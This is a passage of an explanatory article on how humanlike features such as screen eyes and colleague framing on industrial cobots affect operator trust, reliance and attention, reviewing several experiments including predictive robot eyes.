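# Humanlike design and misplaced operator trust in industrial robots and AI agents

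## What is misplaced trust, and what makes a machine humanlike?

Anthropomorphic, or humanlike, design gives a machine human features in the way it looks, moves or communicates, or in the way people describe it. Designers use it most in social robots, such as those that tutor children or keep patients company. Some manufacturers have also put faces on collaborative industrial robots, or cobots, which share a workspace with people without a safety fence. Some employers similarly list an AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps and takes actions) as a member of staff. Humanlike design is usually meant to help people accept a machine, but people who like a machine may stop checking it.

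*The Effect of Anthropomorphism and Failure Comprehensibility on Human-Robot Trust* (Roesler and Onnasch, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment with Sawyer, a commercial cobot with a single arm and, above it, a tablet showing two moving eyes. The arm swung over a storage box and a light flashed at the gripper, as if a camera were inspecting the contents. The arm then carried the box to the operator, the person working with the machine, waited two seconds and let go. The box held Lego bricks, which stood in for small circuit-board parts. The cobot had supposedly checked their number, shape and colour, but the flash was not a real inspection. The operator could start assembling at once or check the parts again. The eleventh and fourteenth of the sixteen boxes each held a brick of the wrong colour.

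Whether the second look is worthwhile depends on how often the cobot is wrong and how serious a missed fault would be. Suppose a look takes ten seconds and always finds the fault, while a missed wrong brick takes ten minutes to rework. Looking then saves time overall if more than one box in sixty is bad. If the fault could injure somebody further down the line, looking is worthwhile at a far lower error rate. The eyes on the tablet do not affect this calculation unless they indicate something about the error rate.

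### Trust and calibration

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or an automated system. Vulnerability matters because someone with nothing to lose has no need of trust. Most laboratory studies put participants at little risk. For example, a student who passes a wrong Lego brick suffers no harm.

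Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust above the machine's capability, and undertrust (Lee and See call it distrust) is trust below it. A trust rating alone is not enough to identify either. Suppose an operator rates two cobots at 80%, meaning they expect each to get about 80 of every 100 boxes right. The first gets 60 right, so the operator receives 40 bad boxes instead of the expected 20 and has overtrusted it by 20 points. The second gets 99 right, so the operator has undertrusted it by 19 points. If the operator keeps checking every box from the second cobot, they spend 1,000 seconds per hundred boxes to save 600 seconds of rework.

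This arithmetic works only because the operator's 80% is an estimate of how often the machine is right, or its perceived reliability. Many trust scales measure something else. The questionnaire that Roesler and Onnasch used has ten statements about the robot's motion, speed, safety and grip, each rated from one to five. Researchers cannot tell whether a score of 42 out of 50 is too high by comparing it with an error rate.

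Lee and See add two further properties of well-placed trust. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability, and the operator who gives 80% to both cobots has none. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment. An operator might rightly trust the gripper and doubt the colour check, or trust the colour check in the morning and doubt it when the light fades. A face belongs to the whole machine and doesn't show which function is weak, so there is some reason to suspect that it would raise or lower trust in every function.

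Both kinds of mismatch have done damage outside the laboratory, even with machines that had no face. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See also cite paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

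### What people say and what they do

Trust is an attitude, and reliance is an action, such as accepting a box, skipping a check or not pressing the stop button. In Lee and See's model, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the operator's intention, and the intention leads to action. Other factors also affect reliance. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because switching it on takes too long, or distrust it but use it because the workload is too heavy to manage without it.

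Researchers measure what people say with trust scales and ratings of perceived reliability. They measure what people do by timing their checks, tracking their gaze, or counting their interventions or the faults they find. Counting the faults found comes closest to measuring what matters in a factory, but it needs many faults per person to be precise, and two in sixteen boxes is not many. The other behavioural measures can mislead. A person can look at a part without noticing that it is the wrong colour, and a shorter check may result from carelessness or practice.

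Roesler and Onnasch's figures, pooled over all their conditions, show how far trust ratings and behavioral measures can diverge. Average trust, given as a single percentage rating, rose from 74 before the work began to 80 after eight faultless boxes, then fell to 73 after the two faulty ones. At the same three points, participants took 17.7, 12.7 and 12.1 seconds to assemble and check a board. They reported losing all the trust they had gained, but their times gave no sign that they were checking more carefully. Time is an imperfect measure of checking here because it includes assembly, and growing skill with the bricks could have hidden slightly longer checks. Still, the ratings alone would have suggested that operators had become wary.

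Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which people answered a questionnaire on their general tendency to trust automation, then monitored an automated system whose reliability stayed constant. Surprisingly, the more trusting people detected 53.4% of the system's failures, while the less trusting people detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine, but say this possibility needs more study.

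A rise in rated trust is not by itself evidence of harm. Operators may have trusted the machine too little before, or they may still check it as carefully as they did. To show harm, an experimenter has to show that operators came to rely on the machine more than its reliability warranted. The best evidence is that they missed faults they would otherwise have found.

### How checking fails

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate justifies. An operator who accepts boxes without checking them is not complacent if the cobot gets 99 in 100 right and a mistake loses only ten minutes. Automation bias means following a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed research on both, which had mostly been studied separately, and explained both through attention. The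 review found that complacency appears when people have several things to do and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention, as when an operator assembles one board while the arm fetches the next box. Experts show it as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, where the operator overlooks a fault because the machine raised no alarm, and to errors of commission, where the operator acts on an alarm that was wrong.

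Vigilance is sustained attention to rare events over a long period, and it can fail even without automation. A person who inspects parts for an hour may miss a defective one simply because defects are rare. A high miss rate therefore does not prove that a machine has made people complacent; the experimenter also needs to know how often the same people miss defects when they inspect without the machine.

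Inspectors use the following terms to count such failures. A hit is a faulty part that the inspector rejects, a miss is a faulty part that gets through, and a false alarm is a good part that the inspector rejects. Precision is the share of rejected parts that were faulty, and recall is the share of faulty parts that the inspector rejected. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 parts are faulty, and a machine flags 60 parts for rejection. One operator then checks every part, and another checks only the 60 flagged ones.

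| | Machine alone | Operator who looks at every part | Operator who looks only at flagged parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 40 | 45 | 38 |
| Misses | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| False alarms | 20 | 15 | 2 |
| Good parts passed | 930 | 935 | 948 |
| Precision | 67% | 75% | 95% |
| Recall | 80% | 90% | 76% |
| Correct decisions overall | 97.0% | 98.0% | 98.6% |

The operator who looks only at flagged parts scores best on precision and overall correctness, but lets through twelve faulty parts, while the operator who looks at everything lets through five. Ten of those twelve are errors of omission, because the machine passed the parts and the operator never saw them. The machine made 30 errors, and this operator corrected 18 of them, all false alarms, but none of the ten that could hurt a customer or a colleague. Overall correctness hides this because faulty parts are so rare that an inspector who passed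 all 1,000 parts unseen would still be right 95% of the time. Recall is therefore the first measure to check where a missed fault can injure people.

### Four routes to a humanlike machine

In *A Taxonomy to Structure and Analyze Human–Robot Interaction*, Onnasch and Roesler (2020) distinguish four ways a robot can resemble a person. Appearance covers a head, a torso or a pair of eyes on a screen. Movement can be humanlike when an arm follows the smooth path and changing speed of a human reach instead of turning joint by joint. Communication covers speech and gesture. Context is everything people hear about the machine, including its name, its supposed history, and whether the manager introduces it as a colleague or as a tool. Describing the same machine in different words is called framing.

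A robot can be humanlike on one of these dimensions and technical on the rest. Sawyer, for example, is still a bare industrial arm when its display shows eyes. Roesler and Onnasch point out that in factories, noise often rules out speech and humanlike movement costs money to implement, which leaves eyes on a display and a friendly introduction as the cheap options. An AI agent that exists only as software usually has no arm to move, so its persona (the name, voice, manner and role through which it presents itself) comes almost entirely from communication and context.

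Results do not carry over easily from one machine to another, even when both are made humanlike in the same way. Onnasch and Roesler compare two lines of research on humanlike movement. Kuz, Mayer and colleagues used a simulated industrial assembly robot and found that humanlike paths and speeds helped people predict what it would do. But Riek and colleagues used a humanoid torso and found that people recognised machine-like movements more quickly than humanlike ones.

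The word "anthropomorphism" adds to the confusion because authors use it both for a robot's humanlike features, such as eyes, and for how people interpret them. In *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, Phillips and de Visser (2026) propose using "humanlikeness" for a property that designers build in and "anthropomorphism" for the process by which people attribute human characteristics to something that is not human. Their example is a robot with eyes that backs away when somebody approaches. One onlooker concludes that it is frightened, another that it is being polite, and an engineer who knows that the eyes are there for show may attribute nothing human to it. An experimenter who adds eyes to a cobot has therefore changed its design, but needs to measure separately whether anyone inferred anything human from them.

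### Why people respond to it

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) gives the standard psychological account of why people anthropomorphize on some occasions and not on others. It names three determinants. The first, elicited agent knowledge, is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and how well it seems to fit. People know far more about people than about robot arms, so they draw on what they know about people, and a human feature makes that knowledge come to mind more easily. Chicago Booth's article *Are you looking at me*, which presents Epley's work to general readers, gives eyes and a voice as features that can trigger this, and adds that such features can be subtle.

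The second determinant is effectance motivation, the wish to explain and understand what another agent is doing. In a workshop, this should be strongest when a machine behaves unpredictably, for instance when an arm stops mid-movement for no visible reason. The third is sociality motivation, the desire for company. On this account, an operator alone on a night shift would be more inclined to treat a cobot as a companion than an operator in a busy team, even if both used the same cobot.

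If the account is right, the effect of a humanlike feature should also change with time. A new operator knows little about the arm and has to rely on knowledge of people, while someone who has worked beside it for a year knows how it behaves and has less need to. Phillips and de Visser expect much the same, with rich attributions in early encounters and more restrained ones later, though not equally in everyone. This is a reason for caution about hour-long experiments with participants who have never met the robot before. The theory also predicts only when people will see something human in a machine, not whether they will then check its work less, which is the point that matters most for safety.

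### The case for humanlike design

Designers have good reasons to make machines humanlike, and one is to help people accept them. A cobot works within arm's reach of people who may not have asked for it. Designers of social robots have long held that humanlike features help people form a relationship with a machine and accept it as a partner, and Roesler and Onnasch expected this to hold for an industrial cobot too.

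Quick understanding is a better reason, at least for safety. People read each other's movements without effort, so a machine that moves or looks around in a familiar way might help an operator predict where its arm will go. EU-OSHA's *Advanced robotics and automation*, a policy brief from the European Union's agency for safety and health at work, reports that people respond faster and more accurately to humanlike movements when a robot picks up and places objects. This evidence also comes from Kuz and colleagues, so it is not independent support. The same brief warns that humanlike features can create false expectations. Operators may expect a robot with eyes to see, and a wrong guess about what a robot perceives or intends could lead to a collision. EU-OSHA advises leaving out humanlike cues that serve no purpose in the task. In effect, this separates decorative cues, which only look human,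 from functional ones, which also give the operator information, such as eyes that turn to where the arm will go next.

The remaining argument for humanlike features is that they might cure undertrust. EU-OSHA notes that mistrust can deter workers from using a robot, and that an operator who watches a robot too closely neglects other work. Such losses did occur in the paper mills. But raising trust helps only if operators start out trusting the robot less than its reliability warrants. Suppose adding eyes to any cobot raises an operator's trust in it by ten percentage points, so that 80% becomes 90%. The operator's estimate is now more accurate if the cobot gets 99 boxes in 100 right, but if it gets 60 right, overtrust has grown from 20 points to 30. A designer who wants to justify the eyes this way therefore needs to know, before adding them, how reliable the particular machine is and how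 reliable its operators already think it is.

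## Do eyes and a face on a cobot make people trust it more?

Rethink Robotics, the American company that made Sawyer, also made Baxter, a two-armed cobot whose screen can display a pair of eyes too. Pilacinski, Pinto and colleagues (2023) write in *The robot eyes don't have it* that the company added the eyes hoping to make users more comfortable. Four experiments have since compared a cobot with a face or another humanlike design with a plainer version of the same machine. In two of them, people judged the robot with the face less reliable. In another they trusted it very slightly more, and in the last the researcher found no significant difference.

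### Ratings of trust and reliability

Roesler and Onnasch expected a face to raise trust. Their participants assembled Lego bricks from boxes that the robot Sawyer handed them. They recruited 50 people and excluded six because of procedural mistakes or extreme results on several measures, leaving 44. Most participants were students, their average age was 24, and none had worked with Sawyer before. One group saw moving eyes on the display and read instructions that introduced the robot as a colleague named Tom. The other group saw the Rethink Robotics logo and read instructions that described the robot as a tool with technical specifications. The arm moved the same way for both groups.

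Participants rated their overall trust in the robot and its reliability as percentages before the work began, after eight faultless boxes and at the end. The table shows the average of the three ratings for each measure, along with two scores for how human the robot seemed, which participants gave before starting work.

| | Eyes, introduced as "Tom" | Logo, introduced as a tool | p |
|---|---|---|---|
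| Perceived reliability | 74% | 83% | below .05 |
| Overall trust | 72% | 80% | .06 |
| Anthropomorphism score (1 to 5) | 1.92 | 1.74 | .30 |
| Human-likeness score (1 to 5) | 1.92 | 1.96 | .81 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the eyes and the name made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below .05, so the reliability gap is significant and the trust gap narrowly misses the threshold. The design had no significant effect on scores from the ten-statement trust questionnaire or on the time people took to assemble and check a board.

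Only one of the four measures of trust showed a significant difference, and testing more measures makes it more likely that one will be significant by chance. The published statistics give a p-value of about .018 for the reliability gap, which misses the .0125 threshold under a strict correction for four measures. On its own, this experiment gives moderate evidence that the eyes and the name made the robot seem less reliable, and fairly good evidence against the large gain in trust that its designers had expected.

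Onnasch and Hildebrandt (2021), in *Impact of anthropomorphic robot design on trust and attention in industrial human-robot interaction*, also found that people perceived the robot as less reliable when it had a face. Like the earlier experiment, theirs used a real Sawyer and compared people who worked with a face on the display with people who worked without one. This second result makes luck a less likely explanation. But Onnasch worked on both experiments and both used the same model of robot, so the finding could still be peculiar to Sawyer's eyes.

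Lower trust is a problem only if people underestimate the robot's reliability. In Roesler and Onnasch's experiment, fourteen of the sixteen boxes were correct, or 87.5%. The group that saw the logo estimated the robot's reliability at 83% on average, and the group that saw the eyes estimated it at 74%. By this measure both groups undertrusted the robot, especially the group that saw the eyes. The comparison is rough, because participants gave the first of their three ratings before the robot had handed over anything, and some may have taken "reliability" to cover the arm's grip and movement as well as its check of the bricks. Still, people seem to have started out sceptical and stayed that way. Across both groups, the average estimate was 81% at the start and only 84% after eight perfect boxes, and it fell to 71% by the end.

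In *Exploring the Effect of Anthropomorphic Design on Trust in Industrial Robots*, Wittmann (2024) had 65 people play a virtual final-assembly game with either a mechanical-looking cobot or a humanlike version of it. Trust rose in both groups as they played, along with ratings of the robot's reliability, functionality and helpfulness, but median trust did not differ significantly between the groups. This result makes a very large effect in either direction unlikely, but it does not rule out a moderate one. Roesler and Onnasch's experiment found a fairly large trust gap of about 0.6 standard deviations, and an experiment with 65 people would miss a true gap of that size roughly one time in three.

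Eyes raised trust in only one of the four experiments, by Pilacinski and colleagues. Thirty-eight people with an average age of 23 put on a virtual-reality headset and faced a simulated Baxter robot across a table. In each trial, a sound signaled that the robot had started to pass them a tool, which they could grab at any moment by pressing a trigger. Everyone completed four blocks of ten trials. The robot's screen either showed eyes or was switched off, and the robot stood either close enough to reach the participant or too far away. After each block, participants answered eleven trust questions on a scale from one to five.

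The eyes raised the average answer by 0.07 points. This is less than the smallest change one person could make, since answering one of the eleven questions one step higher raises their average by 0.09. The effect was still statistically significant (p = .002) because the same people rated every version of the robot and gave all of them nearly the same score, which makes even a small shift detectable. Correlations between the blocks ran from about .90 to .95, where 1 is perfect agreement. The eyes accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in ratings.

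Even this small rise may not reflect trust. Participants saw the robot both with and without eyes, so many could have guessed what the experiment was about, and Pilacinski and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes give the answers they think an experimenter wants. The task also had no planned errors, so there is no error rate to compare the ratings with, and the experiment can't show whether any extra trust was deserved.

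*The Effect of Anthropomorphism on Trust in an Industrial Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes a study in which people reported more trust in a driverless forklift when NAO, a small humanoid robot, was on board as a mock driver. The people had a basic task, such as keeping out of the way of the moving vehicle, and NAO used its gaze. A sign of where the vehicle's attention is would be useful to a pedestrian near a forklift, but a pair of eyes gives no comparable help to someone checking the colour of a brick. The forklift result is therefore only weak evidence that a face raises trust when it gives no information.

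Average ratings can also hide opposite reactions. *Human-robot interaction* surveyed people about pictures of robots, starting with one that had no face. Half of the respondents, 37 people, said they would trust it. When they saw a version with a face, 20 of those 37 became unsure or said they would not trust it. But 52% of the people who had been unsure about the first robot said they would trust the one with the face. The respondents only saw pictures and did not work with either robot. Still, if operators are similarly divided, putting the same face on every cobot will reassure some of them and put others off, even if the average rating barely changes.

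### Eyes that did not make the robot seem human

Roesler and Onnasch gave the robot eyes, a name and the status of a colleague, but people rated it no more humanlike than a robot with a logo. Both versions scored just under two out of five, as the bottom of the table shows. This makes it hard to explain why the humanlike design lowered perceived reliability.

Roesler and Onnasch think that the eyes and the introduction were too little to change the overall impression of a technical machine. The way they collected the ratings may also have contributed, because each person saw only one version, so nobody could compare the eyes with the logo, and they rated the robot before it had moved. With about 22 people in each group, the experiment would reliably detect a difference of about half a point on these scales but could easily miss a smaller one, so the eyes may still have made the robot seem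 a little more human.

The eyes may also have affected people without making the robot seem human. Phillips and de Visser's distinction between design and inference allows for this, since people can react to moving eyes without attributing a mind to the robot. Roesler and Onnasch suggest that the eyes and the name distracted from the robot's role as a precise tool. They add that the eyes looked cartoonish, which people may have found out of place at work. A smiling face on a pressure gauge might similarly make the gauge less credible without making it seem human.

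EU-OSHA suggests instead that a machine may irritate people or seem less reliable when it falls short of the expectations its features raise. If so, the reliability gap should have widened after the faulty boxes, when a robot with eyes had failed to see a wrong colour. Roesler and Onnasch report no such pattern, although their groups were small enough that they could have missed one. The explanation that the eyes looked unprofessional fits better because it predicts a gap from the start. No one has tested either explanation directly. An experimenter could do so by comparing cartoon eyes with plainer ones and asking participants how professional each robot looks.

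The robot with eyes was also the one called Tom, so the name could also have contributed to the earlier result. In *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust*, Roesler (2023) varied only the description of the robot. Among 51 participants, the humanlike description made no difference to general trust. This suggests the eyes were the more likely cause of the earlier result but does not prove it, because a small experiment can miss a small effect and the eyes and the name may have a different effect together.

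### How quickly people worked

Operators might check a cobot's work less if its eyes made them trust it more. Roesler and Onnasch tested this by using video recordings to time how long participants took to assemble and check each board. The time did not differ between the robot with eyes and the robot with a logo, but it included assembly, so a small difference in checking could have gone unnoticed. A better measure would have been how many participants found the wrong bricks themselves, which Roesler and Onnasch do not report. The experimenter told participants after each board whether it was correct, so they could learn about a wrong brick even if they had overlooked it.

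Pilacinski and colleagues found that the handover took longer when Baxter had eyes, mainly when the robot stood farther away, and they count this as lower performance. The result is only just significant (p = .045), and motion-planning software controlled the arm, so a trial could run long or short whatever the participant did. There is a sign in the data that this mattered, because people who were slow with the nearby robot when it had eyes were not noticeably slow with it when it had none (the correlation was .04). They should have been slow both times if trial length mainly reflected how fast somebody works.

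A longer handover is also hard to interpret, because participants could reach for the tool whenever they liked. Those who reached late may have been content to let the robot bring the tool closer. But the eyes may have distracted them, or they may have hesitated to approach the robot, and either of those would be a drawback of the eyes.

### What pupil size can and cannot show

The headset also measured participants' pupils, which were smaller when the robot had eyes. Pilacinski and colleagues treat wide pupils as a sign of trust and conclude that people were more comfortable with the eyeless robot. This interpretation fits poorly with their own prediction that people with higher trust ratings would have smaller pupils.

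The effect of distance is another reason to doubt that wide pupils indicate trust. Participants' pupils were wider when Baxter was close enough to reach them, but their trust ratings did not change with distance. Alertness explains the wider pupils better than trust does, because pupils also dilate when people perceive a hazard. Pilacinski and colleagues note this and caution against using pupil size alone as an index of trust.

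Pupils also widen with mental effort, so the narrower pupils could mean that the robot was easier to work with when it had eyes. In three of the four conditions, participants who found new technology easier to use had significantly smaller pupils, which fits this explanation. But that is a difference between people, and it does not show why the same person's pupils changed when the eyes appeared. The Bial Foundation's *robots have to be human like*, an article from one of the study's funders, mentions another possibility, that wide pupils indicate greater interest in an object.

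Light from the robot's screen is a simpler possible explanation than any of these. Pupils shrink in bright light, and the screen was on only when it showed eyes. Pilacinski and colleagues say the lighting was identical in all conditions. That was true of the virtual room, but a lit screen adds some light of its own, and more of it reaches the eye when a person looks straight at the screen. A third condition, in which the screen showed an abstract pattern of the same brightness, would separate the effect of the eyes from that of the light. Without it, the pupil data are not evidence for either version of the robot.

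Some participants said, unprompted, that the robot with eyes was unpleasant or weird because it seemed to watch them. Pilacinski and colleagues did not ask everyone about this, so we don't know how common the feeling was. Their remarks suggest that a feature meant to comfort people can have the opposite effect on some of them, much as the face did in the picture survey.

### Where people looked

Onnasch and Hildebrandt measured attention more directly, using eye tracking to compare how much participants looked at the robot's display with how much they looked at the areas where the work happened. When Sawyer had a face, participants looked at it and gave less attention to the areas that mattered for the task. This is the easiest behavioural finding in the four experiments to interpret, because it doesn't require inferring a state of mind from pupil width or working speed.

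People look at faces out of habit. Pilacinski and colleagues point out that human eyes carry information about what someone intends to do, that people learn to read them in infancy, and that another person's gaze attracts attention automatically. This is useful in a team of people, because a colleague who glances at the drill is probably about to pick it up. But an operator who looks at a cobot's decorative eyes out of the same habit learns nothing about what the arm will do.

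However, where people look doesn't always show what they are paying attention to. A person can look at a face while thinking about the bricks, and can notice a moving arm from the corner of their eye. It is also uncertain whether the face itself drew people's gaze. Onnasch and Hildebrandt switched an animated face on and off, and anything that moves on a screen tends to catch the eye, so a rotating gear might have drawn as many glances. This distinction hardly matters to a manufacturer choosing between an animated face and a still display, but it would matter to one willing to use a motionless face.

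The distraction could also wear off. Participants in Roesler and Onnasch's experiment spent about 40 minutes with the robot, and those in Pilacinski and colleagues' experiment completed 40 handovers. An operator may complete that many before the first break of the day. After a month, operators might barely notice the eyes on the display. Pilacinski and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest testing experienced robot operators. Until someone does, the evidence for distraction applies best to new operators, who are also the least able to predict what the arm will do.

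### After the robot makes a mistake

Roesler and Onnasch used two kinds of wrong brick to test whether a face matters more once the robot has made an error. Some participants received a light grey brick instead of a dark grey one, an easy mistake to make, and others received a pink one. On a five-point scale, people agreed more strongly that they could have made the grey mistake themselves (3.6) than the pink one (2.4). Roesler and Onnasch expected the pink brick to reduce trust more, especially when the robot had eyes and ought to have seen it. They found neither effect, but each of the four combinations of robot and mistake had only about eleven people, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

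Onnasch and Hildebrandt did find a difference in how people behaved. While the robot worked without faults, participants relied on it to a similar degree with and without the face. After a failure, trusting behaviour fell more steeply among those whose robot had a face. This goes against the hope that people will be more patient with a humanlike robot, though there are competing theories and a good deal of other evidence on that question.

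A steeper fall in trust is not necessarily bad. In Roesler and Onnasch's experiment, one box in eight was faulty. At that rate, a quick check takes much less time than the rework it saves, so an operator would have been right to stop relying on the robot after the first wrong brick. If the same robot had made one mistake in a thousand boxes, an operator who reacted as strongly would have wasted many hours on checks.

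### Distraction beside a moving arm

On present evidence, a decorative face does not consistently raise trust in a cobot. The one increase was tiny, and the two reductions in perceived reliability come from closely related experiments with one model of robot. There is little evidence that such a face makes operators overtrust the robot, and better evidence that it draws their eyes away from the work.

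This matters more next to a cobot than next to most screens, because the arm shares the operator's space. Sawyer can reach 1.26 metres. If its gripper moves at 25 centimetres a second, it travels 12.5 centimetres while an operator looks up at the display for half a second, which is enough to bring it from beside a hand to on top of it. If the operator takes 400 boxes in a shift and looks up once during each handover, they spend 200 seconds of the shift looking at the display while the arm is moving. Cobots work at speeds and forces meant to make contact tolerable, but these limits protect the operator less if the gripper holds something sharp or hot.

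The same glance can make the operator miss a fault, because a wrong brick, a cracked casing or a part that sits crookedly in the gripper may be visible for only a moment before the next step hides it. This can happen even if the operator trusts the robot no more than before, so a trust questionnaire would not reveal it. A company that tests a cobot's face by asking workers how they feel about it could therefore overlook the face's main drawback.

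Glances at the face may still be useful, because the display is part of the robot. An operator bent over a circuit board may not be watching the arm, and moving eyes could prompt that person to look up at the right moment. Testing this would require counting how often people's hands enter the arm's path, or how many faults they miss, with the face on and with it off. The glances would also be easier to justify if operators learned something from them. In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) gave a robot eyes that displayed a reflection of whatever it was attending to. Their 33 participants noticed the robot's wrong actions earlier than they did when the eyes reflected nothing.

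## Do robot eyes help when they show where the arm will go?

Eyes on a cobot's screen can show where the arm will go if the software that plans the arm's movements also controls the eyes. The eyes turn toward the arm's destination just before the arm moves, so an operator who follows them knows sooner which part of the table to keep clear. This relies on gaze cueing, people's tendency to shift their attention to where someone else is looking.

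### How gaze cueing works

Schmitz, Strauss and colleagues (2024) describe Friesen and Kingstone's classic test in *Attentional cueing*. A simple drawn face appears in the middle of a screen and its pupils move to one side. A moment later a letter appears on the left or right, and the viewer presses a button to identify it. The pupils point the wrong way as often as the right way, so there is no reason to follow them, but people still respond faster when the letter appears on the side the face is looking towards. When Schmitz and colleagues repeated the test with 16 people, a correct cue made responses about 11 milliseconds faster.

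The effect is small but very dependable. McKay, Grainger and colleagues (2021), in *Visual attentional orienting by eye gaze*, combined 423 measurements of it and found it in every kind of task they examined. Drawn faces worked about as well as photographs, which is encouraging for putting eyes on a cobot's screen. People also find it hard to stop themselves from following a gaze. *Investigating the Effect of Gaze Cues and Emotional Expressions* describes an experiment by Galfano and colleagues in which a gaze still shifted people's attention when they already knew for certain where the target would appear.

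A gain of 11 milliseconds would not prevent a hand injury. But a cobot's eyes would normally show correctly where the arm will go, so an operator could also follow them on purpose and gain much more time.

Onnasch, Kostadinova and Schweidler (2022), in *Humans Can’t Resist Robot Eyes*, tested this idea online with 184 people. Each group saw a picture of a room with a display on the back wall showing photographed human eyes, arrows, or one of two abstract robot-eye designs. The eyes or arrows pointed to one of eight places, and a letter then appeared there in 80% of trials. People took 620 milliseconds on average to respond when the cue was right and 824 when it was wrong. When it was right, those who saw robot eyes responded fastest. Onnasch, Schweidler and Schmidt (2023), in *The potential of robot eyes as predictive cues in HRI*, repeated the test in a laboratory with 39 people. People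 again responded faster to the robot eyes than to the photographed ones, perhaps because the robot eyes’ bold lines were easier to read.

Both papers conclude that abstract eyes shift attention by reflex. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because people have reason to deliberately follow a cue that is right 80% of the time. A reflex should also slow people down when the eyes mislead them, yet in the laboratory people responded faster to robot eyes than to human eyes even when the eyes were misleading. Onnasch, Schweidler and Schmidt say they find this hard to explain. Neither study established that robot eyes work better than arrows.

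### Eyes that few people used

Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2025), in *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, tested the eyes on a real Sawyer robot. Six coloured squares lay in two rows on a table in front of the robot, and in each trial the arm took six seconds to reach one of them. Participants had to predict which one by tapping the matching square on a tablet. They then did a short memory task, and the sooner they tapped, the more time they had for it. Of the 42 participants, 14 saw abstract eyes on the robot's screen, 14 saw arrows and 14 saw a blank screen. The eyes and arrows turned to the correct square a second before the arm moved, except in two trials in the middle of the session, when they pointed to a wrong one.

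People in the eyes group first looked at the right square after 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 3.3 seconds in the blank-screen group. This difference was significant in the first and last of the three blocks of trials. But the eyes group did not tap the right square significantly sooner, and trust did not differ between the groups.

The most likely reason is that people ignored the cues. Nobody had explained what the eyes and arrows meant, and 20 of the 28 people who saw them said they used them only sometimes or never. Some could not tell whether the eyes were pointing to the front row or the back. Only nine of the 28 noticed that the cues had been wrong.

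Trust ratings fell after the first block, which had no cues, and rose after the block with wrong cues. Several participants had mistaken the arm's curved path for a fault, and they probably grew used to it. So trust changed for a reason unrelated to the robot's real errors.

### The same eyes with an explanation

*Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust* (Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 2026) changed the earlier procedure. The researchers told participants what the cues meant, showed them a demonstration, and exaggerated the difference between near and far squares. They also kept the eyes fixed on the target, whereas in the earlier version the eyes had briefly followed the arm. They ran the experiment twice, each time with 42 people in three groups of 14. Each session had twelve correct trials, then a block of fourteen in which the seventh and eighth cues were wrong,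 then twelve more correct trials. The table shows average times across the three blocks.

| | Eyes | Arrows | Blank screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look at the right square, study 1 | 2.51 s | 2.93 s | 3.27 s |
| First look at the right square, study 2 | 2.48 s | 2.59 s | 3.04 s |
| Tap on the right square, study 1 | 3.71 s | 4.08 s | 4.36 s |
| Tap on the right square, study 2 | 3.58 s | 3.80 s | 4.15 s |

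This time the eyes helped people predict the arm's movement as well as look at the target. Until the wrong cues appeared, the eyes group was significantly faster than the blank-screen group on both measures in both studies. Its lead in tapping was largest just before the wrong cues, at 0.89 seconds in the first study and 0.72 in the second. Each group was small, but the result is unlikely to be luck because the second study repeated it.

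At the 25 centimetres a second used in the earlier example, a gripper travels about 18 centimetres during 0.7 seconds of warning. The study did not test whether operators would use that warning to keep their hands clear. Two tables separated the participants from the robot, and they responded only by tapping a tablet. The time they saved did not significantly improve their scores on the memory task.

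Choosing faster may also have made people less accurate. In the first study, 12% of the eyes group's choices were wrong, compared with 5% in each of the other groups. The gap did not recur in the second study, and scores in the eyes group varied widely, so a few hasty people may have caused it. It still deserves checking, because reaching quickly into the wrong space is worse for a worker than waiting.

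People also watched the arm less when the screen showed eyes. Multiplying the number of glances in the middle block by their average length gives a rough estimate of viewing time per trial. The eyes group spent about one second looking at the screen and about one second looking at the area where the arm moved, while the blank-screen group spent between 1.6 and 1.9 seconds looking at that area. Unlike decorative eyes, these showed people where the arm would go, but if the eyes are wrong, people need to be watching the arm.

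### When the eyes point to the wrong place

After the two wrong cues, people who saw eyes or arrows took longer to tap the right square, and for the rest of that block the eyes group had no significant lead over the blank-screen group. They also looked at the arm for longer at a time, which was sensible because the arm was now a better guide than the cues to where it was going. In the last block, the eyes group again looked at the right square sooner than the blank-screen group, but it regained only part of its lead in tapping.

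These comparisons use the six trials before the errors and the six after, so they measure the effect of lost confidence in the cue. They leave out the two misleading trials, when an operator would be in most danger. In the online study, a wrong cue added about 0.2 seconds to a response on a computer, which gives some idea of the immediate effect. A wrong cue could do more harm beside a real arm, because the operator may already have moved a hand into the arm's path.

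Most people noticed the errors. At the end of the session, 25 of the 28 people who had seen cues in the first study reported the mismatch, as did 22 of 28 in the second. That is a large improvement on nine of 28, but the researchers had changed several things at once, so the explanation may not account for all of it. Eyes and arrows worked about equally well, with 24 people noticing the mismatch with eyes and 23 with arrows across the two studies. Even so, nine of the 56 people missed an error that happened twice in a row, in a session where their main job was to predict the arm's movement.

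Participants' trust changed as one would hope. They rated two statements, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system", from one to five.

| Average trust, study 1 / study 2 | Eyes | Arrows | Blank screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first block | 3.75 / 3.82 | 4.14 / 3.96 | 3.75 / 3.64 |
| After the block with wrong cues | 2.36 / 2.54 | 3.18 / 3.14 | 3.89 / 3.79 |
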